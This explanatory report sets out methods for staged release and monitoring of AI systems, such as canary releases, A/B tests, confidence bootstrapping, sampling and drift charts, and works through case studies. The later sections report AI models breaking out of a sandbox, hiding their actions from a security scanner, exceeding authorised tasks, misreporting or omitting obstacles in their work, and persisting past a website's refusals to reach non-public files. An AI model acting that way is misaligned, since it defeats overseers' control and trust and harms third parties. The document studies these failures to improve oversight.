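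In the unseen run, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new version receives a copy of every live request and decides what to do, but the shop's software discards its reply and blocks its payments. This exposes crashes, slow responses and kinds of request that nobody put in the test set. Like a replay, it can't show how customers would have responded to its replies.

OpenAI did something similar before it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol. This comparison doesn't give a failure rate. If a kind of failure was never flagged in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of one in 18,000, provided that the flagging missed nothing.

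A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version, whose replies now reach customers and whose payments go through. It can miss failures caused by volume. If the agent breaks down when the weekend's requests arrive together, a version with 5 per cent of the traffic may never receive enough requests at once to fail. The stage also has to last longer than the slowest failures take to appear. A forged postage receipt takes about 10 days to be discovered, so at the end of a 10-day canary release the shop knows almost nothing about forged receipts.

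In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, each customer is assigned a version at random, and both versions run on the same days. A sale or a postal strike then affects both versions equally, whereas comparing this month with last month would mix the effects of such events with the effect of changing versions.

Developers can also limit who uses a system or what it may do. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and to widen defensive use later. Such limits reduce the possible harm, but they also change the operational profile. If the shop let its agent handle only whole orders of unused goods, it would measure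 a pfd of 0.00025. That figure would be a poor guide to the agent's reliability on damaged goods, where the pfd is 40 times higher.

Rolling back a deployment also has to be fast. In a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. A shop can shorten the delay between alarm and shutdown by naming in advance who may switch the agent off without asking anyone.

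### What a small stage can detect

The canary release in the plan covers 50 requests a day, or 500 in all. The shop stops the release if there are three or more failures. If m is the expected number of failures, the chance of at most two is e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

| True pfd of the new version | Expected failures in 500 requests | Chance that the shop stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, the same as the old version | 0.5 | 1.4% |
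| 0.002 | 1 | 8% |
| 0.005 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 25 | almost 100% |

This is a good defence against disasters. A version that fails on one request in twenty would reach its third failure after about 60 requests, a little over a day, whereas a general release would cause 50 failures a day. But a version twice as bad as the old one passes 92 per cent of the time. Passing is also weak evidence of reliability, since two failures in 500 requests are compatible with a pfd of about 1.3 per cent.

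To find a moderate rise, the shop needs the randomised comparison. Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the higher rate that the shop wants to be able to notice. The number of requests needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant comes from two conventional choices, 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. The first means that two equally good versions have a 5 per cent chance of looking different, and the second that the shop has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise from p₁ to p₂. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

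| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Requests in each arm | Time at 500 a day in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 5 days |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 16 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 23,500 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 235,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.4 million | 13 years |

For rare failures, detecting a doubling takes about 24/p₁ requests in each arm, eight times the number needed under the rule of three to show a rate below p₁. A supplier with a billion requests a day could collect 2.4 million in each arm within hours, but judging them would be harder. Even the shop's seven-week comparison involves 47,000 requests, which would take one employee most of a year to judge at two minutes each.

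Comparing the two versions in the unseen run takes less work, because both receive the same requests and an employee needs to judge only those on which they disagree. Suppose the old version fails on one request in 1,000 and the new one on one in 500, independently. The shop still needs about 23,500 requests, but it can collect them in 24 days, and the versions will disagree on only about 70. However, mistakes common to both versions stay hidden, and two versions of a language model probably share many. So this method can show whether the new version is worse, but it can't measure the pfd of either.

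A small comparison usually misses a real difference between versions, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are equally good. The plan therefore requires an upper bound on the rise before the shop widens use.

### Looking every day

Few managers would wait weeks before looking at the results. Suppose the shop plans 7,700 requests in each arm, applies the 5 per cent test at five equally spaced points and stops if it finds a difference. Two equally good versions then have a 14 per cent chance of looking different at some point, and with 20 looks the chance is 25 per cent. The measured difference varies by chance, and each look is another opportunity for it to cross the test's threshold. The risk with five looks is lower than the 23 per cent for five separate experiments because each look includes the earlier data.

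The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the looks, so that each of five looks is tested at 1 per cent. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming methods are more efficient. Pocock's uses the same threshold throughout, about 1.6 per cent for five looks, and needs about 23 per cent more data than a single test at the end to keep the same power. O'Brien–Fleming starts with a threshold of about five in a million, relaxes it to 4.1 per cent at the last look, and needs only about 3 per cent more data.

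The method that needs the smaller sample isn't necessarily better for the shop. If the old version fails on 1 per cent of requests, Pocock's rule would stop the new one at the first look if its measured failure rate reached about 2.1 per cent. O'Brien–Fleming would let it continue unless the rate reached about 3.4 per cent. A company that worries mainly about harm to customers should probably accept Pocock's larger sample, or even a false-alarm rate above 5 per cent, since a false alarm would only delay the new version.

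The canary rule needs no correction, because the chances in its table already allow for a third failure at any moment. But those chances apply to a single attempt. If the shop retries a version with a pfd of 0.01 after every stop, that version has a one in three chance of passing within three attempts.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A large, well-timed comparison can still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results on fixed sets of tasks had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for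 flattery and decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had also added the thumbs ratings to the training rewards, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. So the company had trained the model partly to win the same kind of approval it then used to judge the test. A shop comparing two refund agents by customer satisfaction would make the same mistake, because the agent that overpays would probably win.

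OpenAI could have written a better failure rule, since its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. It also had no stage between the small test and full release. If it had first released the update to 5 per cent of users, a clear pattern of complaints might have taken longer to emerge, but far fewer people would have received the update in the meantime. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behavioural problems even when it can't measure them exactly. It also plans tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early stage for volunteers. These changes allow expert doubts to count in deciding whether to stop a release, which matters most for failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

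### Confidence bootstrapping

Comparisons work only for failures common enough to count. For a severe failure that the shop hopes never to see, it needs to know how far it can widen use while the record is still clean. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a method called confidence bootstrapping in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The method assesses how likely the system is to get through a limited amount of further use, rather than its whole life, without the failure. Each clean period then supports a claim about a longer period of future use.

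The calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Let P be the prior probability that the failure can never happen, and q its probability per demand if it can. After N clean demands, the chance that the next M are clean as well is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(N + M)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^N].

The assessor has to state P but not q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that there is always a value of q that gives the lowest predicted reliability. A high q is implausible given the clean record, and a tiny q makes failure unlikely over the next M demands, so the worst value lies in between. If the assessor uses that value, the prediction depends only on P and the ratio k = M/N.

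Suppose the severe failure is a refund to a card that didn't buy the goods. The shop's payment software should make this impossible, and after inspecting it the shop is 92 per cent confident that it does. The agent then handles 30,000 requests in 30 days without such a failure. For the next 150,000 requests, the worst q is about 1 in 81,000. An agent with that q would have a 69 per cent chance of getting through the first 30,000 requests without the failure, a 16 per cent chance of getting through the next 150,000, and so an 11 per cent chance of getting through both. The formula gives (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69), a worst-case chance of about 95 per cent that the next 150,000 requests pass without such a failure.

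Bishop and colleagues call those 150,000 requests the confidence horizon, the amount of future use for which the required confidence holds. At 1,000 requests a day it lasts 150 days, five times as long as the record. If use grows, the shop reaches the horizon sooner. Suppose use rises in a straight line from zero. Total use is then proportional to the square of the time elapsed, so it reaches k + 1 times its present value when the time elapsed is √(k + 1) times its present value. After a clean period t, the horizon is therefore

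(√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

For k = 5 this is 1.45t, so 30 clean days cover the next 43 days instead of 150, however steep the line is.

Many AI services grow faster than that. If use doubles every month, total use reaches six times its present value within about 2.6 months, so the horizon never gets longer than that, however long the clean record. A sudden expansion can shorten the horizon further. After 30 clean days of a canary release at 50 requests a day, the horizon is 7,500 requests. If the shop then moves all its customers to the new version, at 1,000 requests a day, it reaches that horizon in 7.5 days.

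Bishop and colleagues illustrate the same effect with five self-driving vehicles that run on a closed site for two years without an accident. That record would cover the next ten years if the fleet stayed the same size. If the maker then adds 10 vehicles a month, the period covered falls to 10 months before it recovers. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months. A company can therefore decide how short a period it will accept and limit its growth to match.

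The method can't replace prior confidence, as the authors' figures for a 95 per cent chance of no failure make clear:

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Horizon in calendar time under straight-line growth | Prior probability needed that the failure can never happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 of the time elapsed | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 93% |
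| 100 | 9 | 95% |

To predict 100 times further ahead than its record covers, the shop must start with almost all the confidence it wants to end with. The useful rows are those with a ratio near 1, where a clean period raises confidence in another period of the same size from 82 to 95 per cent.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, earlier suggested that aviation already works this way. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. Under their hypothesis, certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation with a small fleet, and that experience then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger one. They proposed asking certifiers whether they found this plausible.

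### How well AI systems fit the assumptions

The calculation applies only while the agent stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model on day 31, the 150-day horizon describes the old agent, not the new one. Under Bishop and colleagues' approach, the shop could still count the old record if it showed convincingly that the change made nothing worse, but this is hard to show for a language model.

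Demands must also be independent and come from the same mix in future as in the past. Bishop and colleagues think independence is a tolerable approximation for rare accidents, but they warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a fleet will run. With AI services, a successful trick can also spread. Once a customer finds a message that makes the agent pay the wrong card, others can send it to a million shops on the same day. People also find new uses for an unchanged system. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A clean record from that earlier year would have contained few such conversations.

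The assumption that failure may be impossible is the hardest one to justify for a language model. Nobody can claim it for ordinary wrong refunds, and with P = 0 the worst case gives no confidence in any future period. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for cars on public roads, and suggest treating a very low accident rate as zero for a short time. In their example, a company is 80 per cent confident that its car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. It wants 90 per cent confidence of no accident during testing, which gives k = 3. It runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If these 13 vehicle-months pass without an accident, they support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, over which even a car that met the bound could have a 1 per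 cent chance of an accident.

A single severe failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that such a failure is possible. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for never failing does fail, its maker normally withdraws it, and the repaired product needs a new prior. Withdrawal seems right for a system that has sent a payment to the wrong card. But a service that handles a billion requests a day will probably have a severe failure soon, even if it is very good, so the method suits the early stages of its deployment better than the later ones.

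### A paused model and a shelved one

The shop's 92 per cent came from ordinary software that confines the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) suggests that confidence in such confinement can be misplaced. The company had given some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. This one kept trying, and after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on a public site. Its user had told it to post them only internally, although the task's own instructions called for public posting.

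The earlier models' clean records had therefore been weak evidence of the sandbox's strength, because none of those models had tested it so persistently. Similarly, an inspection of the shop's payment software might justify 92 per cent for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but not for one that looks for a way round the controls.

The model's other failures included disguising its actions from a security scanner. OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed this behaviour. Because few people used the model and the company monitored them, it found the failures and paused access. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post but could not fully undo its effects, because other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

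Before restoring access, OpenAI built tests from the observed failures and trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model does. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

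The replay was a reasonable but weak entry condition. It covered only known kinds of failure, and OpenAI concedes that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action again. The company doesn't give the number of replays, sessions or hours, so outsiders can't calculate a bound on the failure rate from the clean weeks. Those weeks are also the whole record of the changed system under Littlewood's rule for repaired programs.

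OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the first public stage. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes misreported what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, Jain also described a trade-off between making a model persistent on hard tasks and keeping it within its permissions. The decision spared users a model with known faults, but it also left OpenAI with no public record to show how often those faults would have mattered.

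OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November. By then, OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable models and resumed with their internet access cut off. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. So a fault close to one of those that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 has now reached the public. This is a problem for staged release because users who don't hear about an obstacle are less likely to notice and report the failure it caused.

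## Monitoring systems in use: finding failures and estimating their rate

Users can't report a failure they never notice, so once the refund agent serves every customer, the shop has to look for failures itself. It has a log of every case, but the log records only what the agent did, so somebody still has to decide whether each action was right.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) describes the difficulties people meet when they monitor AI systems in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The researchers also took excerpts from 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and sorted the statements from both sources by theme.

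They arrived at six categories of monitoring: functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Reliability falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. "Operational" here covers only infrastructure issues, such as server problems and downtime.

Practitioners worried more about how to measure functionality than about what to measure. They lacked ground truth, which often arrives late, costs a lot to obtain or never arrives. They also had no agreed baseline, no threshold at which to act and no trusted standard for methods and tools, and they found drift hard to detect. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Fragmented logs are another barrier. The refund agent's model may run on the supplier's computers, the order lookup on the shop's and the payment on a bank's, so nobody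 has the full record of a case in one place.

This qualitative study can't show how common any of these problems is or how often any system fails. The organisers invited specialists, took notes instead of making recordings, and found many of the papers by following citations from a few starting points. If twice as many statements concern one problem as another, that may only reflect who attended. The researchers also didn't test any remedies. On *New Report*, the web page that introduces the study, NIST invites comments while it considers how to help. Ordinary statistics already provides partial answers to some of the problems.

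### Estimating the rate from a sample of logs

Checking all 30,000 requests in a month would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The shop can instead check 3,000, drawn so that every request is equally likely to be chosen. If three are failures, the estimated pfd is 0.1 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper bound is about 7.8/3,000, or 0.26 per cent.

The shop must draw the sample from all the requests that arrived. If its software logs a request only when the case closes, a sample of the log will never include the requests that the agent abandons on Monday mornings.

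A random sample of 3,000 includes only about 150 requests about damaged or disputed goods, where the agent fails most often. In stratified sampling, the shop divides the requests into kinds and decides how many of each to check. Suppose it checks 1,000 of each:

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Failures in 1,000 checks | Contribution to the overall pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order, unused goods | 80% | 0 | 0 |
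| Part of an order, or discounted goods | 15% | 2 | 0.15 × 0.002 = 0.0003 |
| Damaged or disputed goods | 5% | 10 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Total | 100% | 12 | 0.0008 |

The raw share of failures, 0.4 per cent, is far too high, as it would be for a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind. Weighting each kind by its share of real traffic gives 0.08 per cent, close to the true 0.1 per cent.

For a fixed total number of checks, the estimate is most precise when the checks aren't split equally but in proportion to each kind's share of traffic multiplied by √(pfd × (1 − pfd)). The shop can estimate each pfd from last month's results. Here, that means checking about 1,560 whole orders, 830 part orders and 610 damaged goods. These 3,000 checks give an estimate as precise as one from about 5,100 requests drawn at random.

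The upper bound improves less. A simple, safe method is to calculate a bound for each kind at 98.3 per cent confidence, weight the three bounds and add them. With the results in the table, this gives 0.54 per cent, twice the bound from the random sample. Most of that comes from whole orders, which make up four-fifths of the traffic and could still have a pfd of 0.4 per cent after 1,000 checks without a failure. Better methods narrow the gap, but stratifying is useful for learning where the agent fails, and a shop that only wants an upper bound on its overall pfd gains little from it.

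### When the grader makes mistakes

A language model could grade all 30,000 requests in an afternoon, but its errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the agent has become worse and now fails on 0.5 per cent of requests, or 150 a month. The grader flags 80 per cent of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of correct outputs (its specificity). It therefore flags 120 of the 150 failures, along with about 300 of the 29,850 correct outputs. In total it flags 1.4 per cent of all outputs, nearly three times the true failure rate, and about seven in ten flags are false.

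If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the result. Let q be the share of outputs that the grader flags. Then

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here this is (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395/0.79 = 0.005, the true rate. But the correction subtracts two small numbers that are nearly equal, so a slight mistake about specificity ruins it:

| Specificity that the shop assumes | Corrected failure rate |
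|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.13% |
| 99% | 0.50% |
| 99.5% | 1.13% |

An error of half a percentage point gives either an impossible answer or one that is more than twice the true rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. A shop that assumed a sensitivity of 70 per cent instead of 80 would calculate a rate of 0.57 per cent.

To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the shop would have to run the grader on about 38,000 outputs that it knew to be correct. The failure rate would still be uncertain by about 0.13 points either way. Employees could reach the same precision without the grader by checking about 12,000 random requests themselves. The shop could reuse its measurement of the grader in later months, but only while the grader, the agent and the mix of requests stayed much the same.

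The grader is better used to sort outputs for people to check. Employees check all 420 or so flagged outputs and find the 120 real failures. They also check a random 3,000 of the 29,580 outputs that the grader passed. If they find three failures in that sample, the grader probably missed about 30 in all, which brings the total to 150 and the estimate back to 0.5 per cent. The upper bound is about 0.65 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent if employees had spent the same effort on a random sample of all outputs. False flags still take up employees' time, but they no longer distort the estimate. The random sample is essential because the grader may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

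### Sepsis alerts and their answer key

An employee can usually determine the correct answer to a refund question by checking the refund policy. In a hospital, experts may disagree about the correct answer, and an alert can change the record they use to judge it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each hospital patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company's documents and related data gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

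Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent validation of the model, which had been released three years earlier. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

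Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over what counted as a failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* adds that the researchers left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

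The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and the first model used antibiotics as an input. An alert that follows such an order looks like a correct prediction in the log, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

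Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time independent researchers broadly confirmed the developer's claim. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and it still did well on predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

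Even so, at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that used a threshold set elsewhere could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more false alarms, than it expected.

These results may also overstate the model's performance. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases because the patients met the definition within an hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score. If those cases counted as misses, the 60 per cent would fall to 42. The definition of sepsis also required an order for antibiotics and a culture, so the count of failures omits patients whose sepsis went untreated because neither the doctor nor the model detected it.

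An alert can also prompt clinicians to place the orders that later confirm it. The researchers think this had little effect, since the rate of sepsis stayed the same when the new version was introduced. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### How long drift goes unnoticed

A single estimate describes the period it came from. To notice drift, the shop has to keep measuring and decide in advance what would count as a change. It can plot the number of failures on a control chart at regular intervals and investigate when the number reaches a fixed limit.

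Suppose the shop checks a random 1,000 of each week's 7,000 requests. At a pfd of 0.001, it expects to find one failure a week in the sample. If it investigates whenever it finds four or more failures in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year.

This chart ignores several slightly bad weeks in a row. A cumulative sum chart takes them into account. Each week, the shop adds that week's failures x to a running total S and subtracts 1.5, a number between the one failure it expects and the two it would expect if the pfd doubled:

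S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − 1.5).

It investigates when S reaches 3, which also gives about one false alarm a year. If the pfd rises at the start of a week and stays up, the average waits are as follows.

| Rise in the pfd | Wait with the weekly limit | Wait with the running total | Extra failures before the running total reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 weeks | 12 weeks | 42 |
| 2 times | 7 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 40 |
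| 3 times | 2.8 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 38 |
| 5 times | 1.4 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 43 |
| 10 times | 1 week | 1 week | 65 |

The shop notices a tenfold rise in the failure rate almost at once, but takes about three months to notice a 50% rise. By then, the smaller rise has caused about as many extra failures as a fivefold rise causes before the shop notices it. Checking more requests shortens the wait. Lowering the limit does too, but it causes more false alarms.

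The chart can rise because the agent has changed or because the mix of requests has. January's mix would cause a rise, although the month would probably be over before the running total reached its limit. To separate the two causes, the shop can keep a chart for each kind of request. It can also track the mix, which requires no ground truth. If damaged goods went from 5 to 15 per cent of all requests, the shop would receive about 150 of these a day instead of 50 and would notice by evening, but it still wouldn't know how well the agent was handling them.

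A change-point test examines an existing record to find whether and when the failure rate changed. It compares the rates before and after each possible date, then selects the date at which two separate rates fit the record best. Some date will always stand out by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold than a single comparison would. The date helps to find the cause only if the shop has kept a list of what it changed and when.

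### Three faults in Claude, and then three more

In the summer of 2025, the AI company Anthropic couldn't readily connect its users' complaints to the changes it had made. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that worsened its Claude models' answers. From 5 August, its software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could exclude the most likely next word.

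On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message during the period. Some had many more, because the software tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

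Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

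Sampling all traffic would have done little to reveal the first fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of ordinary answers and 10 per cent of misrouted ones are bad. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises from 5 to 5.04 per cent. By the formula for randomised comparisons, detecting that rise would take about 4.7 million checked answers from before the fault and as many from after it. Even in the worst hour, it would take about 12,500 of each. An engineer who compared the two groups of servers directly would need only about 430 answers from each, but could do so only if the log recorded which server produced each answer.

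It is also hard to say when the first fault ended. A notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) lists it as resolved and dates it from 5 August to 4 September. According to the postmortem, the company deployed the repair on 4 September, but it didn't reach all of the company's own platform until 16 September. Anyone judging the repaired system on requests made between those dates would have included some handled by the faulty software. Anthropic also didn't list Opus 3 as affected by the second issue until 12 September, when it updated its page of status notices, *Model output quality* (2025).

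Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and continuous ones on the systems its customers use. But in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again noticed a decline before the company's tests did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
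| A fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from the engineers looking for it. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff had also been using builds that differed from the public ones.

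The company had tested the instruction about shorter messages for several weeks without seeing a decline. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one of them. A drop that small is difficult to see in a small test. If a model's success rate falls from 70 to 67 per cent, a comparison needs about 3,800 independent tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

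Anthropic deliberately reduced the reasoning. In its tests, the change had made results slightly worse and delays much shorter for most tasks, and the company thought the trade-off was worthwhile until users objected. Whether those weeks count as a failure depends on what "as required" meant, which neither Anthropic nor its users had written down.

Outsiders with their own logs can sometimes find failures better than the supplier can. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings closely match the symptoms in Anthropic's account, though the company hasn't confirmed every claim. Such files can show that the tool has changed, but they can't give its failure rate for all users because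 they don't come from a random sample of them.

### Complaints and incident databases

Complaints from Anthropic's users worked well for detecting failures, but a count of complaints isn't a failure rate. Suppose a public database lists 12 wrong payments by one refund agent and three by another. If the first has handled 100 million requests and the second one million, the second has 25 times as many reported failures per request. A reader who saw only the counts would probably choose the wrong agent.

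Several organisations keep databases of this kind for AI, including the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rao and colleagues report that each uses its own criteria, and that workshop participants thought incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. Participants also expected people to answer automatic surveys only if they were unhappy. Some harm is spread so thinly across thousands of people that no single person could report it.

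A trend in failure reports can mislead as well. If reports double in a year while use triples, failures per use have fallen by a third, provided that people report the same share of failures. That share may change, because a widely discussed incident encourages others to report theirs.

A single well-documented report is still useful, because the shop can add that kind of failure to its rule and search its own logs for more.

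### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It was looking for figures on public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and the agent tried other methods until one worked. The agent also wrote files to an internal server.

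TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' misaligned activity. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

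For those 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew of a failure, so either would have counted zero. If every such breach took 54 days to discover, a system's record would show none for its first seven weeks, however many had occurred. Waiting longer helps only if someone is looking for breaches. The website's owner learned of this one because OpenAI reviewed its own agents' activity.

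The failure rule matters here too, because the agent's task was to find information and a grader that checked only the final answer could have marked the run as a success. To catch the breach, the grader would have had to examine the agent's steps, including the refusals and what the agent did after them.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of comparable runs, not just one known breach, and the number of failures is itself uncertain. Diario TI reports that Transluce found three more episodes, in May and June, in which agents probed websites for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and firmly linked only two of the three to OpenAI. These episodes count as failures if the rule covers attempts, but not if it covers only successful intrusions.

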